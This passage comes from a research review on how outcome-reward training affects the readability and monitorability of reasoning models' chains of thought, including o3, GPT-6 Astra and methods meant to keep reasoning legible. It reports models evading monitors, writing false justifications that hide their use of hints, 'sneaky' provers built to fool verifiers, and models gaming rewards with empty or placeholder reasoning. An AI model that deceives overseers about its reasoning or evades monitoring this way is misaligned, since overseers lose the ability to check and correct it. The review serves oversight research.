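Both of these studies use models as readers, so neither measures a third quantity, human comprehension. A language model may recognise shorthand or a foreign phrase that most people would not know, and it does not tire when reading a long transcript. An experiment on human comprehension would ask people to read a chain of thought and predict the answer, or find the step where the reasoning went wrong. The time-limited evaluations by Wen and colleagues came close to this, but their readers judged arguments and programs written for people, not reasoning shaped by a checker.

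### Training runs designed to make text unreadable

Comparing finished models cannot isolate which feature of training makes text unreadable, so participants in SPAR, an AI safety research programme, varied the training themselves. They took two small models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them further on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. A judge model scored how readable the resulting text was.

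The first variable was the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens during training. If a model gives an odd token a probability of 1% and the ordinary one 99%, a temperature of 1.5 raises the odd token's chance to about 4.5%. At that temperature, with a small extra reward for varied output, several runs on school mathematics produced a growing number of strange words while accuracy held steady or rose. At 1.3, or without the extra reward, the runs produced few or none. On a larger and harder collection of problems, a temperature of 1.5 produced strange words even without the extra reward.

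The strange words did not appear to contribute to the solutions. The reasoning between them stayed coherent, and the answer followed from it. Words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" turned up in runs with different random seeds.

The participants also reversed the KL penalty, so that training rewarded distance from the reference policy. The models often still solved the problems in plain language, then added long tails of repeated punctuation or random characters. These tails are an easy way to increase the divergence without disturbing the solution, so reasoning can be entirely readable even when the KL divergence is large.

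The third variable was length. One version of the reward was

1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.002 × (distance in tokens from a target length).

Missing the target by 500 tokens lowers the reward by as much as a correct answer raises it. With a target of 50 tokens and about 30,000 training problems, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly stopped working out the answers and wrote guesses of exactly 50 tokens. When the target fell gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and stayed generally readable, but accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. The participants found no compressed notation that was unreadable to people but still led to correct answers.

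Mathematically, a length penalty should make a shorter style spread if it works about as well as the longer one. These small models may have had no such style available. Pressure toward longer text had a stronger effect in another developer's informal experiment. As a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to forecast events, its reasoning kept getting shorter. A penalty for straying from about 1,000 tokens made the text strange, and a target near 1,600 made it complete nonsense, apparently because the model had to fill space. The developer no longer has the logs, so this result is only a lead to follow up.

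The SPAR runs were short, updated only a small set of added parameters, and sometimes used temperatures that few developers would choose. The high temperatures damaged the final responses as well as the reasoning, which does not happen in R1 or QwQ. The results show that models trained this way can learn to work around nonsense, but they are weak evidence about much larger models trained for much longer.

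### The vocabulary of o3

The best-known large-scale case of hard-to-read reasoning is OpenAI's model o3. Transcripts published by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, contain the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". o3 also uses some words in unusual but recognisable ways, such as "watchers" for people who might inspect its work.

These words are common in o3's reasoning. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. It was more frequent on science questions than in tests for scheming, so selecting alarming transcripts cannot explain its high frequency.

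One of the researchers who studied these transcripts later compared them with reasoning from an earlier stage of o3's training. He concluded that the long repetitions came mostly from safety training, which followed the training for capability and adjusted the chain of thought directly. Before safety training, the repetitions were largely absent, but words had already taken on new meanings. If he is right, the outcome rewards led to the new meanings, and safety training made parts of the reasoning harder to read.

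Some of the vocabulary recurs in published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more frequent where the reasoning was looping.

### Competing explanations

If reinforcement learning had discovered a language more efficient than English, unreadable reasoning should be shorter or more often correct. The near-zero correlation in QwQ is evidence against this hypothesis, as is the failure of the SPAR length penalties to produce a working shorthand. Repeating "disclaim" several times also seems inefficient. Jose's truncation result is the main evidence in favour, but it is weak because the truncation removed too much besides the unreadable text.

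A second possibility is that the odd text is a useless by-product that training never removes. Outcome rewards apply to a whole response, so when a correct solution contains both a good step and meaningless text, the update makes both more likely. If the meaningless text is equally common in right and wrong solutions, these effects cancel on average, but an accidental association with good reasoning can persist. The harmless filler in the SPAR runs fits this account well.

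Jose favours a variant in which the odd tokens carry no content but have become cues for the next useful step. This is consistent with both of his results, since removing the tokens would hurt performance even though they would be no better than English. However, the variant is hard to distinguish from the other accounts. Replacing the unreadable passages with neutral filler of equal length would help tell them apart, because a cue should stop working when the exact words change.

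Word meanings can drift at random, even if the new usage doesn't help the model and isn't reinforced by accident. When the reward depends only on the answer, little keeps word meanings fixed, and they can change as they did among small agents that trained together. The new senses of words in o3's earlier reasoning fit this explanation. But random drift alone should lead separate runs to different vocabularies, and the SPAR runs kept arriving at the same words, so the starting model evidently makes some odd words more likely than others. In OpenAI's models, the same vocabulary could also recur because later models imitate the reasoning of earlier ones.

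Pressure to keep text short explains missing steps better than it explains strange words. Roytburg and colleagues found that the most efficient models had low transfer utility, as one would expect if a concise model leaves out the steps it can do without writing them down.

Researchers also disagree about whether unreadable reasoning is the normal result of outcome rewards or a fault in particular training runs. Those who call it a fault point out that most reasoning models, including several more capable than o3, write fairly ordinary English. Their opponents reply that developers may have trained those models directly on readable reasoning. Anthropic has reportedly said that it did so for models before Claude 4.5, and that later models were first trained to imitate reasoning from the earlier ones. If so, Claude's reasoning is readable partly because of human influence on it.

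One weakness of this reply is that if undisclosed training can explain every readable model, no readable model can count as evidence against the claim. R1-Zero is the best-documented case without such training, and it did become hard to read, though much less so than o3. A much better test than comparing companies' products would be to train one base model twice with the same rewards, once after training it to imitate readable reasoning and once without that step.

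### Private notes and their readers

Another reply is that the text contains ordinary reasoning, written in a shorthand that readers haven't learned. Someone who had seen o3's reasoning from before its safety training compared it to notes on a phone, written in a shorthand that had evolved over time and that nobody else could read. The word "watchers" supports the comparison, because its meaning becomes clear after a few examples.

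The comparison with people's notes works less well for the repetitions, since people do not usually write the same word ten times. In the SPAR experiments, the models could not give a grounded explanation of the odd tokens they had just produced, although a model can use a word without being able to define it. Notes that only their author can read are also of no use to an inspector, whoever is to blame. Whether the text is shorthand therefore matters mostly for the remedy. A glossary or a better-trained monitor could make shorthand readable, but filler has no meaning to recover.

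### Monitorability as a separate measure

Reasoning text is useful for safety when a reader can learn something specific from it, such as whether the model cheated on a test. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, released by OpenAI in December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions. Monitorability depends on both the text and the monitor. For example, a model that writes faithful reasoning in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that knows no French.

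They score it as

share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared.

A monitor that correctly flags 80% of the real cases and correctly passes 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. In one group of tests, the researchers change the prompt in a way that alters the model's behaviour, then check whether the monitor can identify that influence. A second group uses problems with only a few possible routes to the answer, and the monitor looks for evidence of one of them. A third uses tasks such as impossible programming assignments, whose tests the model can pass only by cheating.

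Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the largest scale they tested. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer could also use a smaller model that reasons for longer, which would be about as capable as a larger one and easier to monitor, but would use more compute. The researchers note that their monitorability score would fall if strange tokens hid information the monitor needed.

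This result is reassuring about the vocabulary, but it has limits. The usual monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that may understand OpenAI models' phrasing better than a person or another company's model would. The result also covers only the rewards and models that OpenAI used in 2025. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that monitorability can fall when the reward fails to capture what the developers wanted, so the type of reward matters as well as the amount of training.

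### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's assessment changed with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. The model's system card, the safety report released with it, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter output alone does not explain the difference. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, which also quotes the card, the decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations and refers to how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains.

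The problem with Astra's reasoning is thus mainly missing information, whereas R1's contained passages that made no sense. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in some tests Astra wrote far fewer reasoning tokens than usual, and that some runs contained none at all, only calls to software tools. Those runs have no reasoning text to rate for readability. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

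A model can be less monitorable without behaving worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, people can't check a less monitorable model's behaviour as confidently from its reasoning.

The design of the network may be partly responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, in part of Astra. Such a network passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more computation without putting it into words, whatever reward it trains on. Other reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately limited what could be seen of the model's outputs to improve its abilities. The company had not confirmed this when TNW (2026) covered the dispute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's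 chief scientist, complained of "confused reporting" and promised to write more.

### OpenAI's study of causes

In November 2026, Pachocki and 14 co-authors published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. They measure two indirect indicators of monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought, because a monitor cannot read steps the model never writes. The second is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should look like.

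Models reasoned better without a chain of thought after some changes of architecture, and when the base model had lower perplexity, meaning that it was less uncertain about the next token in real text. A base model can therefore become harder to monitor by getting better at predicting human text, before it receives any reward. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase the second indicator, controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both indicators imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

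Controllability had risen quickly between releases. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express reports success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The three models differ in more than one way, so these figures don't show whether the differences come from the training objective, architecture or general ability.

An earlier study suggests that reinforcement learning has the opposite effect. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities tested whether more than 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in it. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, training with verifiable rewards reduced this controllability by more than a factor of ten, while larger models were more controllable. At the time,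 OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

The two findings may both be correct. November's conclusion that reinforcement learning can increase controllability allows for cases where it does not. Rewarding mathematical answers does not train a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, but rewarding long tasks with many instructions might train it to follow instructions more generally. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require training copies of the same base model with each kind of reward.

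OpenAI reports that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a stronger result in some tests of Astra's successor. However, Inc. Russia reports that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evasion.

Human judgement can also affect the chain of thought by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded chains of thought while training several models up to GPT-5.4. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still aims to avoid such grading because it expects that enough direct pressure on the reasoning would make the reasoning less informative.

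### Readable text that misleads

A chain of thought can be fluent and look complete but still be wrong about what led to the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about test questions. In cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. The reward depended on the answer, so the models received nothing extra for admitting that they had used the hint.

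Failing to mention a hint is weaker evidence of a misleading account than inventing a justification. In 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

Readable reasoning can also mislead another model. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions during a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the increase. The two models came from the same family and may miss the same things, so a monitor from another developer might have done better. Other researchers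 have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

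## Trials of training methods meant to keep reasoning readable

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward affects only which language the model reasons in. Other researchers have tried to keep the reasoning usable by having a reader judge the model's output during training or by giving the model readable examples first. The reader was usually another language model, because training needs many thousands of judgements. Only one of these teams tested how well people could check the results.

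### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first measured how a verifiable reward alone changes a model's writing. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model had been lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text that included human-written derivations, and a small KL penalty kept it near its starting point. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

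Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a check is most useful. Length alone may explain some of the effect, since readers can run out of time on a long solution.

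As a remedy, the researchers set up a game between two models. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, scores how likely each solution is to be right. A prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, training rewards correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role it rewards wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

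A solution's adjusted score is the verifier's score minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1. A solution above it gets its adjusted score if it fits the role, meaning it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't. For example, if a correct solution has an adjusted score of 2 and a wrong one has 1, their rewards are 2 and −1 in the helpful role, and −2 and 1 in the sneaky role.

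Each round trains a new verifier on right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, then trains a new prover against that verifier. Wrong solutions that fooled one verifier therefore appear in the next one's training data, labelled as wrong, and the sneaky prover has to find a different trick.

By the end, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the starting model's, and the prover was much more accurate than the starting model, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated it, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They also acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate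 but more readable. Some of the game's advantage in readability may therefore come from comparing the prover with a model that had trained for too long.

Results were similar when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. When it had 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote poorly. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they also suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

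The researchers tried dropping the roles and rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as ordinary preference training rewards a model for scoring well with a reward model. The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This result and the finding that people increasingly missed the sneaky prover's errors both come from a pilot study with design flaws. The evidence that a small model's difficulties predict a person's is therefore stronger for helpful solutions than for deceptive ones.

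Training used none of the contractors' verdicts, so under the counterfactual definition their opinions about clarity had no influence on the helpful prover, although they found its solutions easy to check. Human writing did influence the prover, because both models had learned from derivations that people wrote. People also supplied the answer key and chose the size of the verifier.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The first, the solver, trains only for correctness and then stays fixed. The second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a weaker model can check them. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested the same division.

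### Sharing a solution with a weaker partner

In tandem training, a weaker model helps write the solution instead of grading it. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues trace the idea to chess in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). In 2024, Hamade and colleagues showed that training a chess program to win alongside a weaker partner differs from training it to win alone. West and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2026, using school mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, their model handed over to a weaker, frozen model at random moments. The stronger model learned to use less jargon and kept its accuracy.

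Jiao and colleagues applied the method to long chains of thought on competition mathematics. They started with two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy, the senior, learns during training, while the other, the junior, stays fixed. Before each word, a fair coin toss decides which copy writes it. A program checks the final answer, and the update applies only to the words the senior wrote. In the pencil problem, the senior might write "five packs of" and the junior "12 make 60". If the senior switched to a private notation, the junior would have to continue from it and would probably make more mistakes, which would lower the reward.

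The researchers switched control between words because with a longer unit, such as a sentence, the senior could keep writing by never finishing it. Switching in the middle of words would break up the text.

For the test, the two models took turns writing one line each. The table gives pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts), averaged over four sets of benchmarks. The last column gives the average negative logarithm of the probability the junior model assigned to each token of the senior's reasoning. Lower values mean the text was more predictable to the junior.

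| Training | Senior alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept | Junior's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best checkpoint (step 200) | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary, step 120 | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 55.24% | 52.09% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem (step 120) | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

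Tandem training barely lowered the senior's solo score, which was 0.7 points below that of the best ordinary model, well within the standard error of about 2 points. Its advantage when working with the junior was 2.3 points, about the standard error of each score. Those errors overstate the uncertainty in the comparison because both seniors faced the same problems, but the effect is still modest and comes from one small model.

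The tandem senior's reasoning was about 9% less surprising to the junior than that of the best ordinary model. This is weak evidence for the method, because the ordinary model's reasoning was even more predictable at step 120. Shorter training could therefore explain the whole difference in surprise, but not the difference in shared work, since the ordinary model kept only 95.2% of its solo score at that step.

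Both KL penalties pulled the senior towards the same frozen junior. The weak penalty changed little. The strong one made the text predictable and preserved most of the score under handoffs, but it reduced solo accuracy by more than five points. A KL penalty compares the two models' next-word probabilities on text that the senior wrote alone, so it does not measure whether the junior could finish the solution. The tandem reward depends directly on whether the pair reaches the right answer.

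A uniform penalty may also suppress useful changes. Jiao and colleagues cite analyses that attribute part of the gain from verifiable rewards to the places where a trained model differs most from its base model. They also cite a report that GPT-6 Astra invented an algebraic shorthand and used it to plan its moves in a set of puzzle games. The SPAR runs failed to produce a working shorthand, so the Astra report is a sign that larger models may have more to gain from one.

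The two kinds of training also led to different writing habits. The ordinary senior overused headings, bold labels and horizontal rules. The tandem senior overused phrases that connect one step to the next, which a partner would need when taking over mid-solution. Tandem training took 9.4 hours to reach the selected checkpoint, compared with 7.8 for ordinary training.

The only reader of the reasoning in these tests was the junior model, which started as an exact copy of the senior model that wrote it, so it may follow text that a person would find baffling. Jiao and colleagues add that joint success doesn't prove that the junior understood the reasoning, because the senior may learn to repair the junior's mistakes or the junior may work out its part independently. They suggest training with juniors matched to particular levels of human skill, but say that no good stand-ins for people's general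 language ability exist yet.

### Whether the model uses its own reasoning

A solution can be easy to follow even if the model chose the answer before writing it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the model's use of the text separately from a reader's use of it in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance measures how much the written reasoning changes the model's answer. The researchers cut the chain of thought after its first k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p(k) that it gives the answer it would have given after the full text of T tokens. Then

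causal importance = average over k of JS( p(k), p(T) ),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

Suppose a model gives 43 a probability of 95% after its full reasoning on the pencil problem. If the probability was already 95% before the first word, the reasoning's causal importance is 0. If the probability stays at 30% for the first half of the text and then jumps to 95%, causal importance is about 0.13. The value depends on both the size and the timing of the jump. The same jump after a tenth of the text would give about 0.03, and after nine tenths about 0.23, although the reasoning settles the answer in both cases. A model that solves the problem quickly and then checks its work can therefore score lower than one that delays the decisive step.

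Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning determines an answer for another model. The researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the steps, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing, so a score near 0 is a bad sign.

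Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks, such as rotating grids of numbers, breaking ciphers and solving logic puzzles, and rewarded only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had largely chosen its answer before it wrote any reasoning. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on one number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, which was the placeholder in the prompt's example of the required format.

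The researchers then trained the Qwen model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, direct answering did about as well, averaging about 5 percentage points higher. On the other tasks, training with reasoning had an 18-point advantage. A verifiable reward can thus leave the reasoning with little content when the task doesn't require reasoning. This differs from the strange vocabulary in R1 or o3, since the text can be in ordinary English and still give the reader almost no information.

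Results were better on harder tasks. On difficult competition mathematics, the same outcome-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. In a 7-billion-parameter model, more tasks also ended with high sufficiency. The decline on simple puzzles is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when a large model works on problems it can solve only by writing out the steps.

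Training the small model on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning raised both measures. For eight tasks on which both had collapsed, the researchers asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to explain its solutions as a teacher would to a student. They then trained the small model to imitate these explanations, leaving out the final answers. After the same reinforcement learning, average causal importance was about 0.4 with 64 examples, compared with 0.05 without any. Sufficiency rose from below 0.1 without examples to about 0.65 with 64 and 0.75 with 512. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more examples.

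Because the runs started from the same model and used the same rewards, this result supports the view that early imitation can have a lasting effect. However, o3-mini's explanations also taught the model how to solve the puzzles, so their clarity may not explain the gain in accuracy. The human contribution was mainly the request for a teacher-like explanation and whatever human judgement had shaped o3-mini.

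Yu and colleagues also tried adding each measure to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + weight × (causal importance or sufficiency).

With a weight of 1, training on either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Three more runs that rewarded causal importance reached similar accuracy, although the ordinary model improved faster at first. The extra reward did not help on tasks the model could hardly solve to begin with.

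A model could easily get a high sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning. The researchers therefore scored the trained models again after removing paraphrases of the question. Sufficiency had still improved, which removed most of the concern. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and measured the result, so training may have exploited its particular weaknesses. Causal importance, which is measured without GPT-4o-mini, also rose, and this is some reassurance. Another model's judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4o-mini's scores, but agreement on ordinary chains of thought would not guarantee agreement on chains that a model had learned to write for one judge.

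As a side effect, the added rewards made models write more concrete steps and explicit calculations, but in less varied language than after imitation alone.

### Reasoning in the user's language

Many people have trouble reading a model's reasoning mainly because it is in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek when the question is in Greek. They counted a chain of thought as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek. Before training, the Alibaba and OpenAI models met this standard on none of 5,156 questions. After imitation training, the four models met it on 97.4% to 98.1%.

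People chose the language of the reasoning, but models wrote nearly all of it. The researchers had commercial models solve each problem in Greek and kept a solution only if its final answer matched the known one. An early version of the training used only Greek reasoning, and the resulting Qwen model failed to follow all 1,000 instructions to reason in English. Adding the English original of each problem, with English reasoning, made the models reason in the language of the question. Even then, when explicitly told to reason in English about a Greek question, the Qwen model did so only 44.8% of the time, and the two NVIDIA models never did.

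The loss of accuracy is hard to determine. The Qwen model's score fell from 80.6% to 73.7%, but repeating an earlier version of the training with different random seeds had moved scores by as much as 7.7 points. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. When the researchers kept the questions and answer language the same and changed only the language of the reasoning, scores differed by 1.4 points, well within the range expected by chance.

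Kirouane and Petrocheilos then set their predictions and success criteria before running reinforcement learning on the Qwen model. They used 2,000 prompts with eight responses each and no KL penalty. One run used random rewards to check for improvement that did not depend on what the rewards measured.

| Reward | Reasons in Greek on Greek questions | Requested answer line missing | Answer leaks into the reasoning | Obeys "reason in English" |
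|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 97.98% | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% |
| Random | 98.06% | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% |
| Correctness, format and finishing in time | 98.22% | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% |
| These, plus matching the question's language | 98.02% | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% |
| All of these, plus obeying language instructions | 98.27% | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% |

The rewards nearly eliminated the format errors that remained after imitation. They helped less with obedience, which rose by 9.1 points and missed the researchers' target of a rise of at least 15 points and a level of 60%. Accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points, but the researchers do not count this as a gain because results varied widely between seeds.

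The third row has the most interesting result for readability, because the Greek reasoning remained intact without a reward for language or a KL penalty, whereas R1-Zero drifted into a mixture of languages. But R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps, more than 300 times the Greek run's 16,000 responses. The Greek run also updated only a small set of added parameters. It shows that a habit learned by imitation can survive a short period of training on outcome rewards, but not how long the habit would last.

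Counting Greek letters doesn't show that a Greek speaker can follow the argument. A language model judged the grammar of a small sample to be as good as before or better, but the researchers did not test whether Greek readers could find errors in the reasoning.

### The objection to rewarding clear text

People read a chain of thought partly to learn how the model reached its answer, and a reward for clarity does not measure that. Suppose two solutions to the pencil problem read equally well, but one describes the steps that led to the answer and the other justifies an answer the model reached in some other way. A judge of clarity gives them the same score, so training does not favor the true account. If the invented account earns 0.1 more reward because it looks clearer, the optimum at β = 0.05 multiplies its odds relative to the true account by about 7.4, making the text easier to read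 but less informative about how the model reached its answer.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that any direct pressure on the chain of thought, including from their own method, may limit accuracy and may encourage a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its policy of not grading chains of thought.

Before training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their reward program against 28 deliberate attempts to cheat it. An early version of the program gave full marks to fluent Greek reasoning that contained no calculation, so they required the reasoning to include an intermediate value that didn't just repeat the answer. This fix works for arithmetic, but a similar rule would be much harder to write for reasoning about a legal dispute or a business plan.

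One reply is that readers often need to check an answer more than they need to know how the model reached it. Kirchner and colleagues separate the two aims, since a legible solution lets a reader verify the result however the model found it. A valid proof remains valid even if the model first guessed the theorem. This is a good defence of the translator, which can produce a clear proof while the solver's reasoning isn't rewarded for style. The defence is less convincing when the text can't prove the claim. If a model explains why it deleted a file, for instance, a reader needs to know the actual reason, which a translator's polished account could conceal.

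Another approach is to reward the model for depending on its reasoning as well as for writing it clearly. Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance would give a low score to a justification written after the model had chosen its answer. Combined with sufficiency, it rules out many empty or undecipherable chains, but it doesn't rule out omissions. If a hint in the prompt steers each step towards a certain answer and the text never mentions it, the steps can still be causally important and easy to follow.

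Tandem training and early imitation avoid the simplest form of the objection, because neither rewards the text for looking clear during reinforcement learning. In tandem training, wording matters only through its effect on the final answer. This still puts pressure on the reasoning, and text that helps a partner continue may not accurately describe what the writer was doing. Imitation applies pressure earlier, and a model could learn the style of a good explanation without its substance. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, causal importance rose after imitation, which suggests that the model did not mainly learn style.

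Leaving the reasoning alone also has drawbacks. Training only for correctness produced the unintelligible solutions that Kirchner and colleagues gave to contractors and the empty chains that Yu and colleagues measured. Jiao and colleagues also cite several studies of reasoning with hidden content that monitors could not recover. A developer worried about misleading text therefore can't assume that an outcome reward will keep the text informative.

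The gains in readability in these trials do not yet establish that the reasoning became a better guide to how the models reached their answers. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model with and without a reward for clarity, then measuring how often a monitor could detect cheating or an unmentioned hint. None of the trials included such a test, though Guan and colleagues' monitorability score would be a suitable measure.
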